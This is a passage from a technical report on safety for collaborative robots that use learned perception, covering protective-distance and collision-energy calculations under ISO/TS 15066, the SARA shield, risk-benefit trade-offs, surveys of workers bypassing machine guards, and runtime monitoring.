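| S_h | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| S_r | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.15 m |
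| C | How far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | 0.10 m |
| Z_d + Z_r | Uncertainty about the positions of the person and the robot | 0.10 m |
| S_p | Protective distance | 1.09 m |

The specification prescribes an assumed walking speed of 1.6 metres per second when nothing measures the person's speed. The person's movement makes up almost 60 per cent of the total distance, so a robot that stops sooner needs much less space. For a UR10e arm that reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in 100, *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives a distance of 0.236 metres, excluding the intrusion allowance and the uncertainty about the person's position.

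Slowing down also shortens the distance required. If stopping time falls in proportion to speed, the robot in the example needs only 0.69 metres at half speed. When stopped, it still needs a gap of 0.36 metres before it may start moving.

### How a perception error enters the formula

A network that locates people affects the formula through its delay and its inaccuracy. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods…* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) measured both for four types of network that used a depth camera. To find the delay, the researchers flashed a light bulb and timed how long the robot took to slow down. The delay was longest when the bulb flashed just after the camera had taken an image, because the system then had to repeat most of its processing. Depending on the network, they had to allow up to 1.4 metres for the person's movement during this delay.

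To measure the inaccuracy, Bricher and Müller compared the networks' output with markers on a person's body. With the best method, the average depth error plus one standard deviation stayed below 15 centimetres when the person was within 4 metres of the camera, but at 6 metres it exceeded 50 centimetres for some body parts. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about one in six is larger than this bound, which is far too many for a safety margin. Conformal prediction avoids this problem by deriving the margin from a chosen miss rate. Bricher and Müller describe their system as a feasibility study, not a certified safeguard.

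In the example, suppose the network estimates that the worker's hand is 0.4 metres further away than it is. The allowance for uncertainty covers only 0.1 metres of this error. The robot begins to stop when the measured distance falls to 1.09 metres, but the hand is actually 0.69 metres away. The person and the arm can together cover up to 0.89 metres before the arm stops, so they can collide. If the arm brakes steadily, it would still be moving at about 0.37 metres per second on contact.

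No allowance can cover a person whom the network misses completely, because there is then no distance to compare with the limit. *A Virtual Fencing Framework for Safe and Efficient Collaborative Robotics* (Pippera Badguna, Arab and Kodavalla, 2025) describes a camera-based fence with this weakness. The robot stops when a network detects a person in the middle half of the image and slows down when the person is nearer the edge. After three seconds without a detection, it returns to normal speed. The network must be at least 65 per cent confident to report a person, so the system treats a crouching worker who scores 60 per cent as absent.

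The camera system of Thumm and colleagues, described in connection with failure rates, does the opposite. It treats an image without a person as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the network's training data. It then falls back on its earlier predictions, which reach only 0.4 seconds ahead. After that, it has no valid prediction to clear the robot's next movement, so missing a person interrupts the robot's work. But this only works if exactly one person is always supposed to be in view, and it doesn't help if the network detects the worker but gets the position of a hand wrong.

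A laser scanner reacts to any object, so it doesn't need to identify people. Its intrusion allowance is C = 8(d − 14), where d is its resolution and both are in millimetres. At a resolution of 30 millimetres, the allowance is 128 millimetres. The scanner will also stop the robot for a passing trolley, but that mistake only causes a delay.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

A collision typically starts with a brief impact. If the person can't move away, the robot then presses the body part against something, which engineers call clamping. ISO/TS 15066 defines brief contact as lasting less than half a second and allows at least twice as much force for it as for sustained pressure. The face and skull are exceptions, with the same limit for both kinds of contact. ISO included these limits unchanged in the 2025 edition of its robot standard.

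A robot controller needs a limit on speed rather than force. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) derive one from a simple model in which the robot and the body part are two masses and the tissue between them is a spring. Each mass is an effective mass, meaning the amount of inertia that takes part in the impact. For the robot, the standard uses the load it carries plus half its moving mass. For a thigh, it uses 75 kilograms, nearly the mass of the whole body, because a standing person's leg cannot easily give way.

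The tissue is under the greatest load when the robot and the body part are moving at the same speed. By then, the energy that has gone into compressing the tissue is

E = ½ μv², where μ = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H).

Here v is the speed of the impact, m_R is the robot's effective mass and m_H is that of the body part. A spring with stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores an energy of F²/(2k). If F is the highest permitted force, the highest permitted speed is

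v = F / √(kμ).

Doubling the permitted force therefore doubles the permitted speed, while tissue that is four times as stiff halves it.

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the standard's values for the hand, which are an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms and an energy limit of 0.49 joules for a blunt contact. A Franka Emika Panda, a common research arm, has an effective mass of about 5.5 kilograms without a tool. The reduced mass is therefore μ = 5.5 × 0.6 / 6.1 = 0.54 kilograms, and the permitted speed is √(2 × 0.49 / 0.54) ≈ 1.35 metres per second.

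If the hand is against a table, it can't recoil, so the tissue absorbs all of the robot's energy. The calculation then uses the robot's full effective mass instead of μ, and the permitted speed falls to 0.42 metres per second.

| Effective mass of the robot | Hand free to recoil | Hand trapped |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 kg | 1.51 m/s | 0.81 m/s |
| 5.5 kg | 1.35 m/s | 0.42 m/s |
| 100 kg | 1.28 m/s | 0.10 m/s |

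The robot's mass matters a great deal if the hand is trapped but hardly at all if the hand is free, because even a heavy robot just knocks a free hand aside. For the same Panda arm, Zanella and colleagues arrive at a speed of about 2.0 metres per second for a free hand, probably because they start from a different one of the standard's force, pressure and energy limits.

The popular rule of thumb that contact is safe below 0.25 metres per second, which is part of the robot standard's reduced-speed mode, may not hold for heavy robots. At that speed, a robot with an effective mass of 100 kilograms carries 3.1 joules, more than six times the limit for a trapped hand.

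### Where the limits came from

Most of the limits are based on a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. Limits based on pain are cautious in one respect, since pain normally begins well before injury. But the study applied pressure slowly, so the higher limits for brief impacts depend on a multiplier taken from other research.

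Sensitivity to pain also differs between people. Zanella and colleagues note that thresholds based on reported pain vary more than thresholds based on physical damage. A sample of healthy adults, for example, reveals little about the pain threshold of a worker with arthritis. ISO/TS 15066 states that its limits come from a restricted set of data and may change.

When a robot clamps a body part, the standard halves the permitted force but still uses the formula that assumes the body part can recoil. Zanella and colleagues argue that this may underestimate the risk, especially for the neck, hands and arms. With the hand values used above and half the permitted force, the Panda arm could move at 0.67 metres per second under the standard's approach, but only at 0.21 metres per second under theirs.

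The standard's rule for estimating the robot's effective mass is also disputed. The real value depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the impact. The standard's estimate is usually too high, which only makes the robot slower than necessary, but in some postures it is too low and allows a dangerous speed.

### Sharp tools

The force and pressure limits assume a blunt contact area of at least one square centimetre, but many robots hold screwdrivers, metal sheets or circuit boards. In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) investigated contact with such objects by dropping weights with sharp ends onto substitutes for the human hand. They carried out 351 tests on pig dew claws and 117 on chicken drumsticks, then looked for damage to the skin, muscle and bone.

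In the safety framework of Thumm and colleagues, the results lower the energy limit for a trapped hand from 0.49 joules for a blunt surface to 0.11 for a thin sheet, 0.05 for a wedge and 0.02 for a pointed edge. With a pointed edge, the Panda arm could move no faster than 0.085 metres per second. These limits are uncertain because neither pig skin nor chicken skin matches the skin of a human hand very well. Heat treatment during slaughter makes pig skin tougher, and chicken skin is thinner than the skin on the back of a human hand.

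A hand that can recoil tolerates much faster impacts than a trapped one. Kirschner, Yang and Elshani (2024), in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, tested this with two pendulums, one representing the robot and the other a hand and arm. According to the summary by Thumm and colleagues, critical skin injuries occurred at 5 to 20 times the impact speed that caused them in a trapped hand. Fingers and the back of the hand also differed in how easily they were injured, so a single limit for the whole hand is a simplification.

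In the same framework, a free hand may receive 2.0 joules from a wedge but only 0.49 joules from a blunt surface, because the two limits are based on different harms. The blunt limit is the point at which volunteers felt pain, while the wedge limit comes from damage to pig tissue. A robot could therefore stay within the wedge limit and still hurt somebody.

### Measuring a collision

Engineers check the calculated speed by letting the robot hit a measuring device, which contains a force sensor and a spring that imitates the stiffness of a body part. Bricher and Müller did this ten times at each of five speeds. They tested horizontal movements towards the worker and downward movements that could squeeze a hand. In the downward tests, pressure also significantly affected the permitted speed.

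IFA's *Correct evaluation of collaborative robot safety* (2021) reports that force-measuring instruments from different manufacturers typically deviated by 5 to 10 per cent in the maximum force they measured under the same load. Because permitted speed is proportional to permitted force, an integrator using an instrument that reads 10 per cent too low would approve a speed roughly 10 per cent too high. A sensible integrator would leave a margin of at least that size.

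Changing the gripper or workpiece may require new measurements. This is a problem for robots that learn new tasks quickly, because the measurements can take longer than the learning.

### SARA shield

The controller SARA shield, which the camera system uses to decide whether the robot may continue, combines distance and energy limits. It doesn't matter to the shield where a planned movement comes from. In each control cycle, it goes through the following steps:

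1. It takes the next small step of the planned movement and adds a braking manoeuvre that brings the arm to a complete stop.
2. It calculates all the space that the arm could occupy until then, and all the space that the person could reach at up to 1.6 metres per second.
3. If the two spaces don't overlap, the arm may take the step.
4. If they do overlap, the shield checks whether the arm could trap the person, and compares the arm's energy with the limit for that type of contact and body part.
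5. If the energy is too high, the arm carries out the braking manoeuvre from the last step that passed.

The arm starts from a standstill and takes a new step only when it has a verified way to stop afterwards. It therefore always has a safe manoeuvre available, as long as the assumptions hold.

To rule out trapping, the shield checks whether the gap between the arm and a table or wall is wider than the body part, or whether the arm is moving away from the surface. This check requires a map of the surroundings. If a worker leaves a heavy crate on the bench and nobody updates the map, the shield could treat a hand between the arm and the crate as free to recoil.

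Thumm and colleagues used a certified device to measure the force of trapped contacts for four tool shapes and five body parts. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its force limit. The shield controls only the initial impact, so a separate force sensor stopped the arm from continuing to press.

To test free contacts, the researchers had the arm strike a pendulum and calculated the energy from the height of the swing. They tested five energy limits and pendulums of about 1 to 6 kilograms, and the pendulum's energy stayed below the limit every time. This test is less conclusive because an impact can lose energy as heat or vibration, so the swing gives only a lower bound on the energy the arm was carrying. The low readings at higher speeds suggest that some energy was lost.

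In the trapped-contact tests, the researchers also entered the position of the body part by hand. The tests therefore show that the arm slows down enough when the shield has the right position, but they didn't cover wrong positions from a camera. The guarantee assumes that the measurement error has a known maximum and that people don't actively move into a harmful contact with the robot.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) calculated a peak energy of 0.295 joules for a factory robot with learned control, which is below the limit for blunt contact with a free hand but well above the 0.11-joule limit for the face. The developers relied on the robot staying below 1.2 metres, where it was unlikely to hit anybody's head. To meet the face limit as well, they would have had to reduce its slow-down speed from 70 to about 43 per cent of normal. Energy depends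 on the square of speed, so this would cut the energy by more than 60 per cent.

### Keeping the limits independent of the learned component

The harm from a wrong prediction depends on whether the safeguard uses that prediction. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023) places SARA shield around a controller trained by reinforcement learning, which learns movements by trial and error. If the controller chooses a movement straight at a person, the shield rejects it and the robot brakes or slows down. Even repeated mistakes of this kind would only delay the robot, provided that the shield receives the person's position from a reliable sensor.

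When a network supplies that position, the shield does not protect against the network's errors. The camera system of Thumm and colleagues depends on a network in this way, and their study used only the test for overlapping spaces, without the energy limits. If a prediction fails in that setup, the shield does not ensure that the arm is moving slowly enough for contact to be harmless.

| What the learned component decides | Possible error | Likely result |
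|---|---|---|
| Which box an object belongs in | The arm swings towards the worker | An independent scanner stops the arm |
| How the arm moves | The planned path leads through the worker | The shield rejects the movement |
| Where the worker is | The hand is closer than predicted | The arm may hit the hand before it stops |
| Which body part is nearest | The network mistakes a face for a chest | The arm may hit the face with up to 1.6 joules instead of 0.11 |

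The last two uses are tempting because they let the robot work faster. Zanella and colleagues calculate that a Panda arm with no information about the person would have to assume that the person's face is trapped and move at only about 0.10 metres per second. It could move more than ten times as fast if it could reliably recognise a less sensitive body part and rule out clamping, but the extra speed is justified only if the recognition is right.

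A safer design lets the network lower the speed but never raise it above a fixed cap. Engineers might first arrange the cell so that the Panda arm cannot reach anybody's face, then set the cap at 0.42 metres per second, the limit for the initial blunt impact on a trapped hand. A separate force sensor would then have to trigger the hand's release. If the network detects a hand early, the arm stops before touching it. If the network misses the hand, the impact stays within the energy limit. A false alarm makes the work take a little longer.

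The speed cap also has to allow for whatever the arm might pick up. Suppose a sorting network misclassifies a thin metal sheet as cardboard. The arm then carries a sharp edge at a speed meant for blunt contact, even though the speed controller is working correctly. With the sheet limit of 0.11 joules, the permitted speed would be 0.20 metres per second, and lower still once the sheet's weight is counted. Engineers therefore have to set the cap for the sharpest and heaviest object that could reach the gripper, or keep such objects off the belt by some means other than the network.

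## How much risk should be removed, and at what cost to the benefits?

A speed cap protects a trapped hand even when the network fails to detect it, but it also slows the robot arm when nobody is near. Most protective measures reduce the system's benefits in a similar way. A reasonable rule is to bring the risk to each worker below a fixed limit, to reduce it further wherever another measure would still achieve a lot relative to its drawbacks, and to use output only to choose among the designs that meet both requirements.

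### The order of protective measures

The draft revision of ISO 12100 (ISO, 2025) still puts design changes first, safeguards second and instructions last. This order follows from how much has to go right for each measure to work. A lighter robot arm hits less hard even if nothing has detected the worker. A scanner has to work when it is needed, and somebody who may be in a hurry has to remember an instruction at the right moment.

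Industrial practice is looser. *Toward Reinforcement Learning for Selection and Parameterization of Appropriate Prevention Measures* (Novak, Weistroffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that integrators reduce high risks by design and moderate ones by technical measures, while lower risks may get only organisational measures or protective equipment. This saves money, but the choice of measure then depends on the risk rating, and firms use different risk matrices. For the same hazard, one firm might redesign a gripper while another puts up a sign.

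| Measure in the sorting cell | Place in the order | What it changes | New risk it may bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better lighting | Design | Likelihood that the network misses a hand | Glare and new shadows |
| Slower conveyor and arm | Design | Likelihood and severity of a blow | More hours beside the arm for the same output |
| Retraining on failure cases | Design | Likelihood of those failures | New errors on images the network used to handle |
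| Independent scanner | Safeguard | Likelihood of contact | Unnecessary stops, which tempt people to switch it off |
| Operator instruction | Information | Likelihood, if people follow it | False confidence that the hazard is under control |

*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that checks kitchen hoods for surface defects at the Silverline factory in Turkey. Strong overhead lamps interfered with defect detection by causing reflections and shadows on the metal and glass. The team added lamps, moved them to spread the light more evenly, put a polarising filter on the camera and retrained the detector on images taken in the new light. The retrained detector was about 85 per cent accurate. Most of the remaining errors were false alarms on white hoods, where the backlit button icons looked like defects. The paper gives no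 accuracy from before these changes, so we can't tell how much each one helped.

Slowing the conveyor and the arm together makes injuries less severe as well as less likely, because at half the speed the arm carries a quarter of the energy. But a batch then takes twice as long, so if halving the speed cut dangerous approaches by 60 per cent per hour, it would cut them by only 20 per cent per batch.

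Adigun and colleagues are right to reserve retraining for failures in better light, because a very dark image may contain too little information for any network to find the hand. But they have not measured how much the retraining would help. Engineers who try it need new test images, since the retraining used the old failures. They also need to repeat the tests the network passed before, because training it to recognise dark gloves may have made it worse at recognising bare hands.

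### What safeguards cost in output

*On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) notes that real cells often use fixed zones or only detect whether someone is present. The resulting slowdowns and stops create dead time and make cycle times hard to predict.

A smaller protective zone leads to fewer interruptions but forces the robot to move more slowly, so it does not necessarily increase output. A fast robot needs a large zone, which people often enter just by walking past. The robot in the earlier protective-distance example needs 1.09 metres at 1 metre per second, 0.92 metres at 0.8 and 0.69 metres at 0.5. Suppose people enter the largest of these zones 80 times an hour, the middle one ten times and the smallest twice, and each entry stops the robot for 15 seconds. The robot would then achieve 67, 77 and 50 per cent of what it would produce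 at 1 metre per second with no stops, so the middle zone would be best.

The best size for a protective zone therefore depends on how people move around the cell, which designers seldom know in advance. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) measured this movement in two working cells at two companies. A camera recorded where people walked over several shifts, and software replayed their movements to count the stops each permitted zone would have caused. In one cell, the proposed safety distance fell from 1.74 to 1.44 metres. Productivity rose by an average of 9 per cent across the two cells. The data are confidential and the sample is tiny, so other causes are hard to rule out. Bajrami and colleagues call the values indicative.

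The camera only produces proposals, which a safety engineer reviews. The existing laser scanner still stops the robot, so a perception error can lead to a poor proposal but cannot disable this protection.

In the factory trial of *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, a learned monitor directly controlled the speed of a robot working without a fence on a live production line. The robot inserted and soldered cables for 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes. To estimate how much the monitor slowed production, the developers recorded the production of ten motors with workers present and replayed the recordings under different rules. The monitor added 9 per cent to production time compared with a robot that never slowed down, while a rule that stopped the robot whenever anything was within 0.2 metres of the table added 23 per cent.

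Switching from the simple rule to the learned monitor would save about 11 per cent of production time. Some of that saving may come not from learning but from the monitor slowing the robot in its outer zone, where the simple rule stopped it. The estimate also relies on recordings, in which people cannot react to a change in the robot's behaviour. The monitor is an uncertified prototype, and a version that met the safety standards might need wider margins.

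The robot was slower than the people it replaced, taking 159 seconds per motor instead of 141. The benefit came from freeing the operator to run another machine and test finished motors. The developers estimate that this raises the throughput of that production stage by 81 to 99 per cent, but that of the whole manufacturing process by only about 5 per cent.

At Silverline, the inspection cell cut the time to check each hood from 82 to 61 seconds and the number of operators at the station from three to one. These figures come from a real deployment, but they compare an automated station with a manual one, so they do not show how much the safeguards reduced the gains. None of the deployment's four performance indicators counted protective stops or injuries.

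Laboratory gains are often larger. *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (Faroni, Spanò and colleagues, 2025) changed the order of a robot's work without changing its safety system. The robot put small packages into one of four boxes while an operator moved around the cell. From about 90 minutes of data, a network learned to predict how much the safety system would slow the arm on the way to each box, and the robot chose the box with the smallest predicted slowdown. This took 18.6 seconds per task, against 24.7 for a random choice and 26.8 for filling the boxes in turn. If the network predicts wrongly, the robot loses a few seconds, but the worker is as well protected as before. However, each method ran for only about 25 minutes, and the operator had to press a button before every new operation.

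The camera-based fence of Pippera Badguna and colleagues brought a smaller gain. In a scripted test, one person approached the robot and left after 30 seconds. Six work cycles took about 90 seconds with separate zones for slowing and stopping, and 97 seconds when any detection stopped the robot. The reported collision avoidance rate was 98 per cent in both cases. A factory could not use a safeguard that fails 2 per cent of the time, so the seven seconds saved are weak evidence of how much time an acceptable version would save.

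### Recording gains as well as harms

Engineers can also use a RiskML model to record gains, since its events can be beneficial or harmful. In the sorting cell, the event "the arm sorts an object without help" would benefit the firm's goal of high output, and "unnecessary stop" would damage it. Engineers can count both events in the same simulation runs they use to count "insufficient distance". Because each goal belongs to an actor, the model also records who gains and who loses.

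The following comparison uses invented figures. Without a safeguard, the arm would injure somebody once every ten hours. It would sort 120 objects an hour if it never stopped, and each stop takes 20 seconds. With the adaptive zone, the arm also runs at half speed for ten minutes of every hour.

| | Fixed zone | Adaptive zone | Learned detection only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a person | A scanner stops the arm at a fixed distance | A scanner slows the arm, then stops it at a shorter distance | A network stops the arm when it detects a hand in the way |
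| Share of dangerous situations in which the safeguard fails | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Injuries per million hours | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| Stops per hour | 45 | 15 | 6 |
| Objects sorted per hour | 90 | 100 | 116 |

A firm could combine these rows into a single score by putting a monetary value on injuries. Compared with the adaptive zone, learned detection sorts 16 more objects an hour and causes 98 more injuries per million hours, or one more injury for about every 160,000 extra objects. At a profit of 50 cents per object, those extra objects earn about €80,000, so a firm that valued an injury at less than that would choose learned detection.

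Novak and colleagues also had to choose weights when they trained a simulated agent to select barriers and speed limits for a robot workstation. The agent's score rewarded lower risk and penalised longer cycle times and lost floor space. The researchers adjusted the weights by hand until the agent prioritised reducing risk, and other weights might have led to a different design. They usefully counted the agent as successful only once every risk had fallen to an acceptable level, so a short cycle time could not make up for a risk above that level.

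### When is the remaining risk acceptable?

The simplest test is a fixed threshold, such as a force limit or a maximum failure rate. If the limit for the sorting cell were three injuries per million hours, the two scanner designs would pass and learned detection would fail. A threshold is easy to check and leaves little room for argument. But it gives a firm no reason to improve a design that already passes, and an estimate may fall just under the limit only because of a doubtful assumption.

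Another test requires firms to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In the British version, a firm may refuse a further measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Moving from the adaptive to the fixed zone would prevent one injury per million hours. It would also reduce output by ten objects an hour, or ten million objects over the same period, at a cost of €5 million in profit. Most assessors would probably call that disproportionate if the injury were a bruise, but they might not if it were a death. A firm would find it much harder to justify refusing to pad the gripper for €500.

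ISO's draft similarly describes tolerable risk as usually the level at which further feasible measures or spending would no longer reduce the risk significantly. It also distinguishes the risk that remains after the designer's measures from the risk that remains after the user's. A designer might accept the risk of the sorting cell on the assumption that the firm will keep the belt well lit and train its staff. If the firm does neither, the workers face a greater risk than the designer accepted.

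Engineers can also compare the new risk with the risk of the old way of working, which is easy to overlook. If sorting by hand caused ten strain injuries per million hours, both scanner designs would be an improvement. But counting injuries is not enough, because a crushed hand is a different harm from a strained shoulder. A dangerous starting point also makes almost any new design look good. If sorting by hand had caused 200 strains per million hours, learned detection would pass the comparison, although the adaptive zone has a fiftieth of its injury rate and sorts nearly as many objects.

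The comparison also needs data on the old work, which firms often lack. Ünal and colleagues measured the operators' mental demand before and after the change and found that it fell significantly. Without injury figures for either period, it is unclear whether the station also became safer.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

In the invented comparison, the firm benefits from the extra objects, but it is the worker whose hand is injured. Adding up harms and benefits hides this, because the total can be positive even if one group only loses. Workers may also benefit, for example from less strain or less tedious work, but they do not always see the change as an improvement. At Silverline, operators appreciated the reduced noise and physical effort, but several felt less engaged and were wary of leaving quality decisions to the AI. Their average score on a scale of readiness to use new technology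 was 2.88 with the new cell, compared with 3.18 for manual work.

One answer is to set safety limits that no benefit can override. The arm may then not exceed the force limit for a hand, even if doing so would let it sort more objects. ISO's ranking of safety before cost supports this. But ISO asks for the greatest "practicable" reduction in risk, so cost still matters once a design is within the limits. The limits should also apply to each person rather than to the group's average. If ten people work in a cell and one of them does all the reaching in, that person's risk is ten times the average.

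Another reply is to give workers a say. They know how often people reach over the belt and which steps they skip when the line is behind schedule, so involving them should improve the risk estimate as well as make the decision fairer. According to ISO, employees and trade unions could take part in drafting the revised standard. That gives them some influence over general rules but none over the belt speed in their own cell. Workers who fear losing their jobs may also agree to risks they would otherwise refuse, so participation works best on top of minimum limits.

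Workers have a particular interest in being consulted when a firm records their movements on camera to redraw the protective zone. When Bajrami and colleagues looked for companies to test their system, they encountered uncertainty about data protection and found none beyond the original two.

### When unnecessary stops lead people to bypass safeguards

The fixed zone in the invented comparison has the lowest injury rate, but only if people leave the scanner on. With 45 stops an hour, somebody will be tempted to disable it. With the scanner off, the arm would injure a person once every ten hours. In a working year of 2,000 hours, an extra 72 seconds with the scanner off would cancel the fixed zone's advantage over the adaptive one. If workers switched it off for two hours a year, the fixed zone would be about as dangerous as learned detection.

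Bypassing safeguards is common in industry. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) reports on a survey of 839 people in Germany, most of them safety professionals. On average, they estimated that people had bypassed the safeguards on 27.2 per cent of the machines in the companies they knew, and that the safeguards on 10 per cent of machines were permanently out of action. About a quarter knew of an accident caused by bypassing, and about as many knew of a near miss.

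These estimates come from people the insurers reached through trade fairs, journals and social media, so the true share could be quite different. About 1,000 experts in an earlier German study put the share of affected machines at 37 per cent or more, as DGUV reported at the time. The fall to 27.2 per cent might be a real improvement or a result of asking different people.

The survey covers machinery in general and had no questions about false stops from robot sensors, but the reasons it found for defeating safeguards are still relevant. People usually defeat a safeguard when it slows down a task or makes it impossible, and 63.3 per cent of respondents named troubleshooting as a typical occasion. Of the respondents, 45.4 per cent said that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, such as doors that stop the machine when opened. Only 14.9 per cent said so of light barriers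 and similar devices, which get in the way less. This suggests that a scanner that stops the robot only when necessary has a good chance of staying in use, whereas one that stops it for every passer-by may not.

Managers have a large influence on bypassing. Where they tolerated it, respondents estimated that 33 per cent of machines were affected, compared with 22.9 per cent elsewhere. Respondents in those workplaces were also twice as likely to know of an accident caused by bypassing (36.8 against 17.9 per cent). This does not prove that tolerance causes the accidents, but half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware of the bypassing, a problem that training only the operators would not solve.

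When asked what would help, 72.4 per cent of respondents chose intelligent safeguards, which include cameras that can tell people from machinery. Learned perception could therefore make a cell safer by preventing unnecessary stops, provided that its missed detections do not outweigh the gain. Firms may be slow to adopt it in existing cells because any change to the safety concept requires a new risk assessment, so it is easier to get the zone right before the cell goes into operation. For this reason, the two companies that worked with Bajrami and colleagues were reluctant to change a concept that had already passed its acceptance test.

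Designers can also remove the reason for bypassing safeguards. According to the survey report, operators have an incentive to defeat a safeguard if the machine has no safe mode for the task they need to do. In the sorting cell, the worker has to reach in to retrieve misplaced cubes and to teach the arm. A teaching mode in which the arm moves slowly enough for contact to be harmless would let the worker do both without switching off the scanner.

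## How is risk monitored after the system goes into use?

An assessment made before a cell goes into operation describes its lighting, products, workers and software at one moment, and all of these change. Lamps age, a customer orders parts in shiny packaging, and a new colleague reaches across the belt from the other side. A classifier that keeps learning during use changes slightly with every demonstration. In the invented sorting cell, a lamp that failed more often was alone enough to make breaking the distance limit five times as likely.

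Engineers can watch for such changes in four places.

| What they monitor | Example in the sorting cell | Change it can reveal | Change it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scene | Distance, arm speed, light level | The worker stands closer than planned | Dirt on the camera lens |
| The inputs | Brightness and contrast of each image | Dirt on the lens | An error on an ordinary-looking image |
| The model's performance | Share of objects in the wrong box | The classifier has adapted to the dark | A problem with detecting hands |
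| The incident record | Protective stops, near misses, injuries | A habit that nobody had modelled | Anything that has not happened yet |

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, make a similar division between operating conditions, inputs and model behaviour. They tried it on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their check of the operating conditions uses the aircraft's position and angles, for example a roll of at most 10 degrees either way. It could not detect the fog, blur and noise that the researchers added to the images, because it doesn't use the images. Only about 64 per cent of the available training images met their specified operating conditions, and they removed the rest before training.

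### Scoring danger from moment to moment

Dynamic risk assessment recalculates the danger continuously while people and robots work. Katranis, Plahl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach*, turn three measurements of the scene into hazard indicators between 0 and 1:

- The distance indicator is 1 if the person is within a minimum safe distance d_min. Further away it falls as e^(−α(d − d_min)), where α sets the steepness, and it is 0 beyond the robot's reach.
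- The speed indicator depends mostly on how fast the robot moves. Three quarters of it is ((v − v_min)/(v_max − v_min))², with v_min usually 0.25 metres per second. The remaining quarter is (1 + cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between the robot's movement and the direct line to the person.
- The head indicator is 1 − e^(−(φ/c)²), where φ is the horizontal angle between the direction of the person's head and the robot's gripper, and c sets the steepness. It is 0 for somebody who faces the gripper and reaches its maximum at about 90 degrees.

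The total score is a weighted average in which the head counts double:

R = (r_distance + r_speed + 2 × r_head) / 4.

Katranis and colleagues chose the double weight because only one of the three indicators concerns human behaviour. The total is 0 if the robot moves more slowly than v_min or the person is out of reach.

They tested the method on two recordings of a UR10 robot arm handing an object to a person, one safe and one dangerous. The arm moved the same way both times, and the speed indicator peaked at about 0.55 in each recording. In the dangerous recording, the person stood much closer at the start, the distance indicator stayed high for longer, and the head indicator was almost constantly at its maximum because the person was looking away. In the safe recording, the head indicator stayed near 0.

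The scores therefore distinguished the two recordings, but this was an easy test because the dangerous recording showed a distracted worker and head orientation makes up half of the total score. A single pair of recordings also can't show that higher scores go with more injuries.

The weights can produce odd rankings. Suppose the arm moves at top speed straight towards a worker who is facing it and is already within the minimum distance. The distance and speed indicators are both 1, the head indicator is 0, and the total is 0.5. Another worker, near the edge of the arm's reach with a distance indicator of 0.1, has turned away while the arm passes sideways at 0.4 metres per second. If the top speed is 1 metre per second, the speed indicator is 0.155 and the total is about 0.56. The distracted worker gets the higher score, although the attentive one is about to be hit. Katranis and colleagues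 sensibly advise users to check the separate indicators as well as the total.

These scores, like the one Huck and colleagues used to guide their simulations, are not probabilities, and an arm that slowly crushes a hand gets 0. They also leave out most of what determines severity, so a padded gripper and a knife get the same score at the same speed. Head direction is a rough sign of attention, since a worker can face the arm while thinking about something else, or look away because the task requires it. Katranis and colleagues leave measurement uncertainty to future work, so a camera that puts the worker in the wrong place would produce a wrong score without any warning. The method seems most useful for tracking changes in a single cell. For example, a distance indicator that stays high for longer each week is a reason to investigate.

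### Recordings with real collisions

Testing such a monitor properly requires recordings of collisions, which are rare. In *LiHRA*, Plahl, Katranis and colleagues (2025) staged three accidents in which an actor collided with a Franka robot arm. The actor took boxes from the arm, polished boxes that it held up, and stood near it while it worked. The researchers recorded each activity once safely and once with a collision. A lidar sensor 13 metres from the robot recorded the scene, and trackers measured the positions of the actor's head, hands and shoulders. The dataset contains 4,431 labelled 3D images, or about seven minutes of recording.

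Plahl and colleagues then estimated the force on the gripper. They calculated how much torque each joint should need for its movement, subtracted this from the measured torque, and converted the difference into a force. The collision during the handover produced a pronounced peak. The other two collisions were less evident, because the arm's compliant controller absorbed part of the impact and the robot stopped before the force built up. Intended contact, touching the table and carrying a box also produced peaks. The calculation left out the gripper's weight, which shifted the estimates by a few newtons throughout.

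If engineers set a simple force alarm low enough to detect gentle collisions, it would probably also go off during ordinary handovers. To tell the two apart, software would have to identify which contact the task requires at each moment.

Three collisions are also too few to measure how often a monitor misses one. Even if a monitor caught all three, its true miss rate could be as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The recordings are more useful for developing monitors than for demonstrating their reliability.

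### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

When a network supplies the positions, engineers also want a warning when its output may be unreliable. They commonly look for out-of-distribution inputs. Dario and colleagues use a simple check that computes the brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges in each image. It rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images, for example in the outermost 1 per cent. In the sorting cell, this check would detect a failed lamp. It would probably miss a dark glove in good light, because the glove hardly changes the image as a whole.

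Dario and colleagues add a monitor inside the network to catch errors on ordinary-looking images. During training, the monitor stores the ranges of internal values that accompany correct detections. In use, it rejects any detection whose values fall outside those ranges.

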